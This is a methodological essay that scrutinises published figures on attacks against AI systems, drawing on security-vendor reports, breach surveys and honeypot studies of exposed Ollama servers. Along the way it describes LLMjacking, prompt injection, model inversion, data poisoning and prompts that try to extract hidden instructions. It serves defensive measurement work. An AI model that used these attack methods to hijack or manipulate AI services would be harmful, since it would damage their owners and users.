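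All three versions count leads, and hardly any leads turn into warnings to customers. The blog post links the rise to companies' widespread adoption of AI and says the extra leads make it harder to tell malicious activity from expected AI behaviour. A coding assistant that opens hundreds of files at its owner's request could presumably generate some of these leads, so the figure may mostly reflect customers using more agents.

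### A wider count of intrusions

CrowdStrike also changed what it counts in its threat hunting report. Earlier editions covered only interactive intrusions, in which a person is at the keyboard inside the victim's network. The August 2026 edition adds automated attacks and reports that intrusions rose by about 4%, compared with 27% in the previous edition.

The two percentages measure different things, and THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) rightly warns against putting them on one multi-year chart. CrowdStrike concludes from them that growth has slowed sharply. It attributes the plateau, perhaps correctly, to attackers putting more effort into complex campaigns and less into crude, high-volume ones.

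Where CrowdStrike announces the change, it doesn't say whether it also added automated attacks to the earlier year's count. If it did, the 4% is a fair comparison for the wider category, but hands-on intrusions alone might have grown much faster or slower. If it didn't, the 4% compares a count that includes automated attacks with one that doesn't. For example, if the earlier year had 1,000 hands-on intrusions and the later year had 1,040 intrusions of both kinds, 150 of them automated, then hands-on intrusions would have fallen by 11%, to 890, while the reported count rose by 4%.

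The same doubt applies to the increases for particular industries, such as 11% for financial services and 17% for academic institutions. THE Journal treats these as direct comparisons, which is reasonable if CrowdStrike recounted the earlier year. The figures also cover intrusions of every kind, so a large rise or fall in attacks on AI systems could leave them almost unchanged.

### Sysdig's figures for stolen model access

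A 376% rise in credential theft aimed at AI services has been attributed to Sysdig, the company that named LLMjacking and that monitors the cloud accounts the thieves use. The figure doesn't appear in the Sysdig post cited as its source, Morin (2026), *LLMjacking*. Sysdig published that post on 24 February 2026, before the end of the quarter that the figure is supposed to cover.

Morin does argue there that LLMjacking has become an organised trade, with a marketplace that resells stolen access through Telegram and Discord. In *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, published in July, Morin (2026) says that attackers deliberately target AI infrastructure as a priority. She cites the keys stored there and intrusions that Sysdig observed, but gives no growth rate. The 376% figure may come from other Sysdig material, but it has no definition, starting number or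 traceable source, so it shouldn't count as evidence of growth.

Sysdig's 2024 growth figures for LLMjacking differ greatly depending on the unit counted. The company reported a tenfold increase in requests to language models in July, but only a doubling in the number of internet addresses involved over the first half of the year.

The request count is especially sensitive to short bursts. iTWire's *The rise of LLMjacking* reports that Sysdig recorded just over 85,000 requests that July, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 in a spike on 24 July. The rest of the month had about 9,000. If the tenfold rise started from roughly 8,500 requests a month, the two bursts account for nearly all of it. The 2026 campaign that CrowdStrike recorded sent more than twice as many requests in two minutes as Sysdig had logged in that whole month. Because one thief's script can send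 so many requests so quickly, the request count is a poor measure of how many thieves there are.

### Attacks that the companies can't see

Sophos separates "malicious use of AI" from "malicious targeting of AI", which is close to the distinction between attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. But it puts fake AI apps under targeting, so a total for that category, which Sophos doesn't give, would include attacks that don't touch an AI system. Based on cases, Sophos judges that most AI-related threats are still emerging or largely theoretical, while attacks on the tools developers use to build AI are happening now.

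Sophos also warns that attackers probably use AI more often than any security company can prove. In May 2026, for example, it found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against security products. Sophos could establish this only because the attacker had left the whole development setup on a machine it could examine. It found no sign of AI in the finished malware, so a victim who had only the malware would have had little reason to suspect that AI had helped make it.

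The warning applies to attacks that use AI. Security companies probably undercount attacks on AI systems too, but more because they lack sensors in the right places than because the attacks leave no trace on the victim's systems.

Even if companies undercount attacks that use AI, those attacks aren't necessarily growing faster than the figures show. If attackers use AI in 1,000 attacks every year, and a company can prove it in 20 cases one year and 60 the next because its analysts have improved, its count triples although the number of attacks hasn't changed. The count can also understate growth. Morin notes that AI-written attack code is often recognizable, for example by comments that explain each step. If attackers learn to remove those comments, the number of proven cases could fall while their use of AI increases.

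## Surveys of organisations about attacks on their AI

Security companies count the attacks that their own sensors and analysts detect. Surveys rely on reports from victims, so they can include attacks that no outside company was watching for. The answers depend on what the victims noticed and how they understood the question. Two companies publish yearly surveys that cover attacks on AI systems. For almost the same twelve months, one found that 13% of organisations had suffered a breach of their AI, and the other found 74%.

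### IBM's sample of breached organisations

The lower figure comes from IBM, whose yearly study of data breaches began in 2005. The Ponemon Institute recruits and interviews the participants, while IBM sponsors the work and analyses the results. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to include questions about attacks on AI. It covers 600 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Ponemon interviewed 3,470 people at these organisations. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations breached in the following twelve months.

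The study includes only organisations that have suffered a data breach, so "20% of organisations" in its results means 20% of breached organisations. Converting that to a share of all organisations requires knowing what share are breached each year, which can't be determined from the study. If one in ten were breached, 20% of breached organisations would be 2% of all organisations.

IBM defines a data breach as an event that potentially puts personal, financial, medical or other confidential records at risk. A company would not qualify for the sample if attackers only ran up its bill through LLMjacking or only broke in to mine cryptocurrency. The survey also excludes very small and very large breaches, and the breaches included in the 2025 edition ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records.

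### The rise from 13% to 21%

In the 2025 edition, 13% of the organisations said that a security incident affecting one of their AI models or applications had led to a breach. In the 2026 edition, more than 20% reported "a breach targeting AI models or applications", according to IBM's press release, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). Two law firms, Baker Donelson in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) and Alston & Bird (2026), give the exact figure as 21%. The number of organisations rose from about 78 to about 126.

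Those descriptions differ slightly, because an "incident" could be an accident, while "targeting" implies an attacker. If the interview question changed in the same way, the 2026 figure uses a stricter definition and the true rise is larger than the reported one. However, the 2026 causes include cloud misconfigurations, which aren't among the five causes charted in 2025. Giving people an extra kind of incident to report could have raised the total.

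In 2025, another 8% of organisations weren't sure whether their breach involved an AI security incident. If all of them had suffered one, the 2025 share would also have been 21%. That is an extreme case, but part of the rise could come from better monitoring, which would turn some "unsure" answers into "yes".

Wider use of AI could explain the rest of the increase. As a hypothetical example, if half of the breached organisations ran AI applications in 2025 and 80% did in 2026, then 26% of those using AI reported a breach of it in each year. IBM expected the share of organisations reporting such breaches to grow as companies built more AI into their systems.

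IBM asks separately about shadow AI, meaning AI that employees use without their employer's approval. Baker Donelson reports that the share of organisations with a security incident involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43%. This rise is much steeper, but such an incident need not be an attack on the AI. An employee could cause one by pasting customer records into an unapproved chatbot, with no attacker involved.

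### Reported causes and missing access controls

In 2025, the most common cause of the AI incidents was supply-chain compromise through apps, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces that programs use to exchange requests), at 30%. It was followed by model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers (24%), evasion (21%), prompt injection (17%) and data poisoning (15%). In 2026, compromised apps, plug-ins or APIs accounted for 27%, as did cloud misconfigurations.

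IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes from the 2026 answers that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding systems rather than flaws in a particular model. This conclusion fits the break-ins at AI servers described earlier, but the 2025 answers support it less well. Organisations could name several causes in 2025, and for every hundred organisations there were 77 mentions of the four causes that exploit the model itself and 30 of the supply chain.

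The 2025 answers may be unreliable on this point, because more organisations reported model inversion than prompt injection, even though model inversion takes some skill and leaves little trace beyond a series of odd queries. Some respondents may have used the term for any leak of data through a chatbot. If so, the survey overstates the number of attacks that meet the narrow rule.

Among organisations with a breached AI system, 97% in 2025 and 92% in 2026 lacked proper access controls for AI. These percentages are hard to interpret without the same figure for organisations that had no AI breach. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that only four in ten organisations in the 2026 study limited access to their AI systems, so about 60% did not. If the two questions measured the same thing, about half of the organisations without an AI breach lacked controls. The large difference from 92% suggests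 that access controls help, but a company that has just suffered a breach is also more likely to judge its controls inadequate.

### What the breaches cost

In 2025, breaches that targeted an organisation's AI cost $4.46 million on average and breaches in which the attacker used AI cost $4.49 million, both close to the $4.44 million average for all breaches.

The 2026 figures are further apart. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) gives an average cost of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for the rest. The average was $6.04 million when attackers used AI and $5.03 million when they didn't. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million, although Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) mistakenly gives it as $6 million.

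The $5.33 million average probably covers more than the 21% of breaches that targeted AI. If every breach belongs either to the group averaging $5.33 million or to the one averaging $4.70 million, the first group must make up about 46% of breaches to give the overall average of $4.99 million. That group may therefore include shadow AI incidents, which cost $5.39 million on average.

Model inversion was the most expensive attack on AI, at an average of $6.07 million, followed by prompt injection at $5.89 million. If inversion was as common as in 2025, its figure comes from about 30 organisations, so a few very costly breaches could have raised it a lot. The costs are also estimates. In the 2025 study, interviewees marked a position on a number line for each category of cost instead of giving an exact sum.

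### The 56% increase in AI-enabled breaches

IBM gave more prominence in 2026 to attacks that use AI. One in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, which the press release calls "a 56% increase over last year". The report's web page, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), restates this as a 56% "increase in AI-driven attacks".

The 56% is the relative increase in the share of breaches in which attackers used AI, which rose nine percentage points, from 16% in the 2025 edition to 25% in the 2026 edition. The number of such attacks could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. For example, if attackers used AI in 160 of 1,000 malicious breaches one year and 160 of 640 the next, the share would rise from 16% to 25% with no change in the number of attacks using AI. The study can't detect such a fall in total breaches, because Ponemon recruits about 600 organisations every year however many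 breaches there are.

The 16% and the 25% may be shares of different totals. The 2025 report gives the 16% as a share of "data breaches", and IBM's press release that year, *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), gives it as a share of "breaches studied". Only 51% of those breaches were malicious, and the rest came from human error and IT failures. The 25% is a share of malicious breaches, which made up 55% of the total in 2026, according to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). The costs support this, since both $6.04 million and $5.03 million are above the average for all breaches, which would be impossible if the two groups made up all breaches.

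But IBM's wording varies here too. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) says that more than one in four "organisations globally" reported AI-generated attacks. The published percentages allow three readings:

| Base of the two shares | AI-enabled breaches in 2025 | AI-enabled breaches in 2026 | Share of all breaches studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breaches in 2025, malicious breaches in 2026 | 96 | 83 | 16%, then 14% |
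| Malicious breaches in both years | 49 | 83 | 8%, then 14% |
| All breaches in both years | 96 | 150 | 16%, then 25% |

The first row follows the wording of the main report and press release, and shows AI-enabled breaches becoming slightly less common. The second row is probably right, because IBM divided one share by the other, which makes sense only if both have the same base. If it is right, the 2025 report described its figure wrongly.

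The share of attacks reported as AI-enabled also depends on whether victims recognise that the attacker used AI. A finance clerk who has spoken to a deepfake of the chief executive knows afterwards that AI was involved, but the recipient of a well-written phishing email usually doesn't. Deepfake impersonation rose from 35% of the AI-enabled attacks in 2025 to 45% in 2026, while AI-generated phishing fell from 37% to less than 20%. A shift towards deepfakes would raise the reported share even if attackers used AI no more often.

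None of this measures attacks on AI systems, though press coverage can give the impression that it does. ITPro's *One-in-five breaches are now AI-related, IBM warns* (2026) describes the 22% of British firms that reported AI-generated attacks as having had an "AI-related security breach", a phrase that could refer to an attack on an AI system or an attack that uses AI.

### HiddenLayer's surveys

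HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI models, surveyed 150 IT security and data science leaders for its first report (HiddenLayer, 2024) and announced that 77% had "identified breaches to their AI in the past year". For its second report, in 2025, it surveyed 250 IT leaders, and 74% reported "definitely knowing" that they had had an AI breach in 2024, "up from 67% reporting the same last year".

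The previous year's headline figure was 77%, not 67%. The new figure, 74%, is three points below that headline but seven points above 67%. HiddenLayer doesn't explain the change in its announcements, but the word "definitely" suggests a reason. The first survey may have let people answer "definitely" or "probably", with 67% choosing the first answer and 10% the second, and the 77% may have combined them. HiddenLayer has used graded answers elsewhere, since its 2026 announcement counts people who call shadow AI a "definite or probable" problem. If this guess is right, 74% should be compared with 67%, and the 77% included people who only suspected a breach.

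That shadow AI figure has a similar problem. HiddenLayer (2026) reports a rise from 61% "in 2025" to 76%, but the 2025 announcement said 72% saw shadow AI as a major risk. The 61% matches the share who called shadow IT a problem in the first survey, according to BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI*. The questions may have differed, but readers can't rely on the earlier year in HiddenLayer's comparisons.

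In 2026, HiddenLayer announced that 31% of organisations didn't know whether they had suffered an AI breach in the past twelve months. The announcement doesn't give the share that knew of a breach, but it can't be more than 69%, which is at least five points lower than in 2025 if the question was the same. The size of the survey is also unclear, because the announcement gives 250 respondents while HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the page for the full report, refers to "500+ security professionals".

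### Why one survey found 13% and the other 74%

Timing can't explain the gap, because HiddenLayer asked about 2024 and IBM's period began and ended only two months later. The gap is more puzzling because IBM included only companies that had suffered a data breach, which should, if anything, report more breaches of their AI than companies in general.

Part of the explanation is probably how much AI the companies run. Companies in HiddenLayer's first survey averaged 1,689 AI models in production, and in the second, 89% of respondents said most or all of their models in production were critical to their success. IBM's study covers 17 industries and doesn't require an organisation to use AI.

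The meaning of "breach" probably matters more. To count in IBM's 13%, an incident must have led to a data breach of the size IBM studies. HiddenLayer's announcements don't define an AI breach, but 45% of respondents in 2025 identified breaches from malware in models downloaded from public repositories. A company that downloads such a model, finds the malware and deletes it before any data leaks might well tell HiddenLayer it had an AI breach, but without another incident that year, it wouldn't be in IBM's study.

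A commercial interest in alarming numbers alone can't explain why HiddenLayer's and IBM's figures differ more than fivefold, because both companies have one. HiddenLayer sells a scanner that checks downloaded models, so it benefits when this kind of breach looks common. IBM also sells security products for AI, and its investment arm, IBM Ventures, has invested in HiddenLayer.

The 13% figure is more useful for estimating how often serious data breaches involve an organisation's AI. The 74% figure may be a fair measure of how many heavy users of AI have had some security problem with it, but without a definition it is hard to use for anything else.

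### How much of the change could be chance

Even random samples of the same population give slightly different answers. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* organisations, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

The standard error is 1.4 percentage points for IBM's 13% of 600 organisations and 1.7 points for the 21% of 602. The standard error of the change is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.2 points. The rise of eight points is almost four times as large, so chance would be very unlikely to produce it.

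HiddenLayer's samples were smaller. If the 67% comes from the 150 people in the first survey, its standard error is 3.8 points, and the standard error of the 74% is 2.8 points. The change then has a standard error of 4.7 points, so a rise of seven points could easily be chance. The last column in this table gives a range of about two standard errors either side of the change. Ranges calculated this way would include the true change in about 95% of random samples.

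| Comparison | Sample sizes | Change in points | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 13% to 21% | 600 and 602 | +8 | 2.2 | +4 to +12 |
| HiddenLayer, 67% to 74% | 150 and 250 | +7 | 4.7 | −2 to +16 |
| HiddenLayer, 77% to 74% | 150 and 250 | −3 | 4.4 | −12 to +6 |

The formula assumes that every organisation in the population had the same chance of being chosen. Neither survey meets that condition. IBM states that its sampling wasn't scientific and that margins of error "can't be applied to this data". It recruits different organisations each year and matches them by industry, headcount, location and size of breach, but it doesn't mention matching them by use of AI. It didn't test whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that took part, and it believes its sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. HiddenLayer's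 announcements don't describe how it found its respondents.

The calculation still gives a minimum for the error. Uneven recruitment adds more, which a larger sample doesn't remove. HiddenLayer's rise is too small to distinguish from chance even without that added error, so it is very weak evidence of growth. IBM's rise is large enough to be reasonable evidence that breaches of AI systems became more common among the kind of organisations that take part in its study. It doesn't show whether individual AI systems became more likely to be breached.

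### Breaches that victims don't find or don't report

A survey can only count breaches that somebody discovered. In IBM's 2025 study, the organisation's own security team found the breach in half of the cases, an outside party found it in 31%, and the attacker revealed it in 19%. Extortionists have a reason to reveal an attack, but someone using a stolen model key or copying a model through its answers does not. Surveys probably miss such attacks more often than they miss ransomware.

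Some victims also don't report breaches they know of. In HiddenLayer's 2025 survey, 45% of organisations had chosen not to report an AI-related breach for fear of harm to their reputation. In 2026, 53% admitted withholding a report for fear of backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure. HiddenLayer doesn't specify in its announcements whether these organisations kept the breach from regulators, customers or the public, or whether the percentages cover all respondents or only those that had a breach. With 250 respondents a year, the eight-point rise could also be due to chance.

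Withholding on this scale would greatly affect any count based on public reports. If victims withheld 45% of 100 breaches in one year and 53% of 117 in the next, there would be 55 public reports in each year, even though breaches had risen by 17%. If victims became more willing to report, the public count would rise faster than the number of breaches.

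## Decoy servers that record attacks on AI services

Surveys miss attacks that victims don't notice or don't report. Researchers can avoid both problems by putting a fake AI server, called a honeypot, on the internet and recording every request it receives. The honeypot's owner has no reason to hide any of these requests, but deciding which of them are attacks is hard.

### How a decoy imitates an AI server

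Many of these decoys imitate Ollama, free software for running open models (ones anyone can download) on your own computer. Other programs send requests to an Ollama server to check its version, list its models, download or delete a model, or put a question to one. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, so if a server's owner opens it to the internet, anyone can send it any of these requests. Owners have opened many thousands of Ollama servers this way.

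Elzer and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, built a decoy that runs no AI model. The simple version sends fixed replies in the correct format. A more elaborate version keeps track of what each visitor has done, so its list of models changes when the visitor adds one. It can also do basic sums and repeat a word on request. The decoys delay their responses because real models take time to respond. A visitor who asks for a model with 8 billion parameters waits 512 seconds for the simulated download.

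*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), a decoy system from the University of Luxembourg, also does without a real model, because one would cost more to run and visitors could misuse it. However, a visitor who asks a question that requires some reasoning will notice the fake. Hammouchi and Lenzini also warn that a common way of packaging server software replaces every visitor's address with a single internal one. This can ruin a count without anyone noticing, because the log looks complete even though all the requests seem to come from one source.

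A decoy has no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspicious. But some organisations, including the search engines Shodan and Censys, contact servers all over the internet to catalogue them, and Elzer and colleagues caution against treating all such traffic as malicious. Benign scanning can also cause steep increases in traffic. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, reported in its brief *At The Edge Clear* (2026) that scanning of industrial control systems rose 513% in one week of March 2026, and judged most of it benign.

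Scanning means contacting many servers to learn what they run. It becomes an attack when the sender tries to misuse a server, for example by running code on it, stealing its passwords or using its model without permission. Attackers also scan, so a harmless request can be the first step of an attack. The request alone rarely shows who sent it or why.

### GreyNoise's 91,403 "attack sessions"

In January 2026, GreyNoise announced that its Ollama decoys had captured 91,403 "attack sessions" since October. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in the eleven days from 28 December. Whoever used those addresses was looking for servers that would give access to commercial models, and tried the names of more than 73 models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

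Most of the messages were harmless. The most common was "hi", which GreyNoise recorded 32,716 times, followed by "How many states are there in the United States?", at 27,778. GreyNoise thinks the sender chose such messages to avoid setting off an alarm while finding out which model would answer.

The five messages that GreyNoise lists occurred 88,570 times in total, so a "session" was close to a single question. Elzer and colleagues count sessions differently, ending one only when a visitor has sent nothing for 30 minutes. Under that rule, 80,469 sessions would become two if each of the two machines had kept asking questions for eleven days without a half-hour break.

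The other 10,934 sessions include a second campaign, from 62 addresses in 27 countries. It tried to make servers contact an outside address, a standard test for a certain kind of flaw. Some of its requests went to a text-messaging service instead of Ollama, and GreyNoise included them because they arrived with the others. GreyNoise wrote that the people behind this campaign were probably "security researchers or bug bounty hunters" (people who look for flaws in return for a reward). It added that the scale and the Christmas timing suggested they were pushing the limits of acceptable research.

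The campaign that tried to exploit a flaw was probably research. GreyNoise attributed the other campaign to a "professional threat actor", although it consisted mostly of trivial questions. The best evidence for this attribution is that GreyNoise had previously seen attempts to exploit more than 200 flaws from the same two addresses. That history makes an innocent explanation less likely, but both addresses belong to hosting companies, which can reassign an address to a different customer. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter post, treats the case as a turning point.

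GreyNoise's other argument, that eighty thousand requests "represent investment", is weaker because a simple script can send that many short questions at almost no cost. *Bucklog's Machine* (hrbrmstr, 2026), a post on GreyNoise's research blog, describes a group of scanning machines that produced 13 million sessions in 90 days, 96% of them from nine addresses.

Stevens, at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of internet attacks, found the same question in his own decoy's logs (*How many states are there in the United States?*, 2026). He took it as a search for open models, "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them." Using them without permission would be LLMjacking, but the question shows only that somebody may be looking for a model to use. His sighting also shows why researchers shouldn't add up counts from different decoy networks, since the same scanner can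 appear in several.

#### The figure in the news

The headline of Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* has two mistakes. It counts sessions as attacks, although most were test questions, and it suggests that the hackers used the fake servers, which were GreyNoise's decoys. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, repeated the number on 16 January 2026 in *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems*. eSecurity Planet's *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions* uses GreyNoise's unit, "attack sessions", but describes the targets as AI deployments, although no company's AI system was involved. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* is worded more carefully and opens by saying that attackers have been "probing" servers. GreyNoise bears much of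 the blame because it chose the term "attack sessions".

The number also seems less dramatic next to other scanning. Over about the same three months, hrbrmstr counted roughly 91,000 events of scanning websites for WordPress plug-ins, the add-ons that many sites use. In the March week with the industrial scanning, GreyNoise recorded 51,801 sessions of Ollama scanning out of 279.5 million total sessions, or about one in 5,400.

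GreyNoise reported that Ollama scanning rose by 37.9% that week, but the size of the rise depends on the period used for comparison. The March week's roughly 7,000 sessions a day were several times the October to January average, but about the same as in the eleven days when the two addresses were active. GreyNoise may also have used different sets of sensors for the two counts.

### The Danish study

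Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. They put one simple and one elaborate decoy in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and another pair on their university's network. The decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

| What the request did | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the software version or for information about models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
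| Sent text to a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Tried to download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

More than half of the requests that sent text to a model contained simple arithmetic, such as 7 times 8. Visitors probably sent these to check that a model was there and how good it was. Only 19 prompts were toxic, including a request for instructions to make an illegal drug. Visitors also tried 501 times to download abliterated models, which don't refuse requests, so some may have wanted forbidden output even though they didn't test for it on the decoys.

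Nearly all the attempts to change models were downloads, and all 3,832 of those came from 45 addresses. More than half used names that suggest a test, such as the name of a model that doesn't exist. A visitor might do this to find out whether the server would accept the command.

A small number of requests were clearly attempts to exploit the server. In about a hundred, the visitor entered a file path or web address where a model name belonged. Some of these requests tried to reach files containing cloud passwords or private login keys, and others tried to make the server contact another machine. In some of the 121 requests to create a model, visitors tried to run code on the server, including a cryptocurrency miner. Another 27 requests, most or all of them also to create a model, planted a message asking for a bitcoin donation. Even if every request to create a model counts as an attack,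 these groups contain fewer than 250 requests, or less than 0.1% of the total.

The share is larger if it includes attempts to get information out of the model. Visitors sent 4,148 prompts about the model or the system it ran on. Many asked which model it was, but some tried to extract its hidden instructions or passwords. If all of these count as attacks along with the toxic prompts, the total is about 4,400, or 1.5% of interactions. Depending on the definition of an attack, the total from the same log could therefore be 250, about 4,400 or 290,887. Elzer and colleagues describe the types of attack they saw rather than give a single total.

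#### One address, 63,690 requests

Half of the visitors to each decoy sent it no more than two or three requests, but a single address sent 63,690 to one of the simple decoys. This must have been the decoy in Frankfurt, because the simple decoy at the university received only 47,134 requests in total. That address accounts for 41% of the Frankfurt decoy's traffic and 22% of the whole study's. Without it, the study would have recorded about 227,000 interactions.

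The two simple decoys received 203,303 requests, more than twice the 87,584 that the two elaborate ones received. But about the same number of addresses contacted each pair, 1,799 for the simple decoys and 1,859 for the elaborate ones.

Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, also found that a few sources sent much of the traffic. Between February and June 2026, its decoys received roughly 60,000 requests from 235 addresses checking whether a server was working. Two sources sent about 44,000 greetings to models. Zenity Labs says that none of the requests it describes is a complete attack, but it takes their "sheer volume" as a sign of a malicious campaign. Volume is poor evidence of a campaign, because two machines can produce so much of it. Zenity Labs also reports that threat databases had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious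 or malicious, which is better evidence but not conclusive.

### Attacks among the scans

Decoys do record serious attacks. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, ran a language-model decoy and recorded an intruder installing a program that gave remote control of the server and could add a cryptocurrency miner. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes several groups using exposed servers as free, anonymous computing power for their own AI work, which is LLMjacking.

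Hammouchi and Lenzini ran one server that imitated 14 AI services for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. In 601 of the requests, the sender tried to run a program that would search the server for passwords and keys, including keys to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The program was written for servers running LiteLLM, one of the products involved in the break-ins that Microsoft investigated. A more capable version arrived three days after the first, so someone was still developing it.

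All 601 requests in this attack came from three addresses, so the attack made up 2.5% of all requests but involved only about 0.1% of sources. The three addresses sent the same unusual software identifier and may have belonged to one person. Hammouchi and Lenzini present the trial as a test of their software and make no claims about AI servers in general.

A decoy can record only attacks that reach it. It can't record the theft of a model key from a developer's laptop, a customer copying a model through a paid account, or hidden text in a document that a company's assistant reads, though these attacks may be common. Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, which isn't surprising because their decoys had no model and no documents.

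### Daily rates

The published totals of 91,403 attacks on AI servers in January and 290,887 in September don't establish that attacks tripled, because they aren't adjusted for the number of days and decoys. The obvious correction is to divide by both. The table includes HIVE-AI, a decoy system by Yáñez and Tobón. Elzer and colleagues report that it received 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days at one site.

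| Study | What it counted | Imitated software | Count per day | Count per decoy per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | Sessions | Ollama | About 850 to 1,300 | Unknown |
| HIVE-AI | Requests | Five AI services | 834 | 834 |
| InferD | Requests | 14 AI services | 432 | 432 |
| Danish study | Requests | Ollama | 3,463 | 866 |

GreyNoise's rate is a range because its announcement gives only the months of data collection. The period must have lasted between 69 and 108 days, since it began in October, included the eleven-day burst and ended before ThaiCERT's notice. GreyNoise also didn't state how many decoys it ran. If it ran one, its rate per decoy would be at least as high as in most of the other studies, while ten would mean about 85 to 130 sessions per decoy per day. Without the two busiest addresses, the combined rate for all decoys falls to between 100 and 160 sessions a day.

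The rates for HIVE-AI and the Danish study are almost equal, probably by coincidence. The HIVE-AI figure combines requests to five imitated services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, for an average of 167 a day per service, while the Danish figure covers Ollama alone. Yáñez and Tobón built their system mainly to test an automated way of analysing attacks rather than to measure how common they are.

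The software a decoy imitates can affect how many AI-related requests it records even more than these figures suggest. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes a general-purpose decoy that recorded 52 queries related to AI products between 10 March and 13 April 2026, fewer than two a day. Another contributor to the center counted roughly 200 AI-related requests in two weeks on an ordinary server with no AI software.

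The Danish decoys give the strongest reason not to read a trend into the table. All four imitated the same software during the same 84 days, but their daily averages ranged from 244 requests for the elaborate decoy at the university to 1,859 for the simple one in Frankfurt. A researcher who ran the elaborate decoy one year and the simple one the next could report a rise of more than 600% even if scanners behaved the same way in both years.

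### A design that could measure growth

To measure growth, researchers would need to run decoys for several years with the same imitated software, replies and type of network. They would also need several locations so that one busy visitor couldn't dominate the result. A second set imitating ordinary web servers would help to separate growing interest in AI from a general increase in scanning.

The main measure of growth would be the number of distinct sources each week, rather than the number of requests. HoneyLabs' sensors recorded between 50 and 80 distinct addresses a week on Ollama's usual port from March to late May 2026, according to *What scanners are actually trying against AI infrastructure* (2026). That doesn't suggest rapid growth, but three months is too short to say much, and a modest rise could fit within that range.

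The number of addresses is an imperfect measure of the number of attackers, because one person can rent many addresses. In the campaign that GreyNoise attributed to researchers, 99% of the attacks from the 62 addresses had the same technical signature. Researchers who count attacks could group sources by signature and publish the number of groups alongside the number of addresses. They could also report known scanning services separately, using the same rule every year.

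Researchers need a separate count of sources that attempt an exploit, with a fixed definition of an attempt. These counts are small, so they can change a lot by chance. If sources arrive independently, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root. A rise from three sources in one period to six in the next would be a doubling, but the difference of three has a standard error of about three (the square root of 3 + 6), so it could easily be chance. To distinguish a 50% rise from chance at about two standard errors, researchers would need around 40 such sources in the first year and 60 in the second. At the rate in the InferD trial, one decoy would record about 20 a year, so two or three well-placed decoys might be enough.

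If the decoys were kept unchanged for a few years, the version of Ollama they imitate would be out of date, and attackers might have moved on to other software or learned to recognise the decoys. Researchers could run old and new versions side by side for several months before retiring the old one, to measure how much of any change in the recorded attacks came from the switch. If they also stored complete requests, they could search earlier years for kinds of attack they learned about later. Elzer and colleagues have published their decoy's code and their data, with addresses disguised, so another team could repeat the 84-day recording next summer.

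## Counts of software flaws and exposed AI servers

Counts of known flaws in AI software, and of AI servers open to the internet, measure the opportunity for attack rather than attacks themselves. Attackers never use most known flaws, and a server can stay open for months without anyone breaking in.

Researchers and software developers report most flaws, so a rise in these counts is better evidence of their attention than of attackers' attention. Security companies sometimes still treat the counts as evidence of attacks. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a Trend Micro report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, found that recorded flaws in AI systems rose 34.6% in 2025, almost twice as fast as flaws in all software, and interpreted this as a sign of "increased attention from attackers".

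### Kaspersky's tenfold rise

In August 2026, Kaspersky reported 935 recorded vulnerabilities in AI and language-model services for the second quarter of the year, ten times as many as in the fourth quarter of 2025. Of these, 119 were critical (scoring above 9.0 on a standard ten-point severity scale), almost five times as many as before.

The fourth-quarter figures must have been about 94 flaws, about 24 of them critical, so the critical share fell from about 26% to 13%. The share may have fallen because people who look harder find more minor flaws. Missing scores could also lower it, because a flaw without a score can't count as critical. Of the 6,086 AI flaws that Girnus and colleagues collected for 2018 to 2025, 2,829 had no score.

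Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026), the report behind the announcement, combines GitHub's security advisories, Russia's BDU database and the CVE list. A CVE record is an entry in this public list of known software vulnerabilities, and its number lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

The report has no rule for deciding which products are AI services. It describes them in one place as language models, AI tools and similar plug-ins, and in another as projects that "either integrated AI tools or offered them as the core product". Under the second description, the count might include an accounting program that added a chatbot, along with flaws unrelated to the chatbot.

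One product, the AI agent OpenClaw, also accounted for more than 200 of the quarter's 935 CVE records, or over a fifth. If it had none in late 2025, the count without it rose a little under eightfold.

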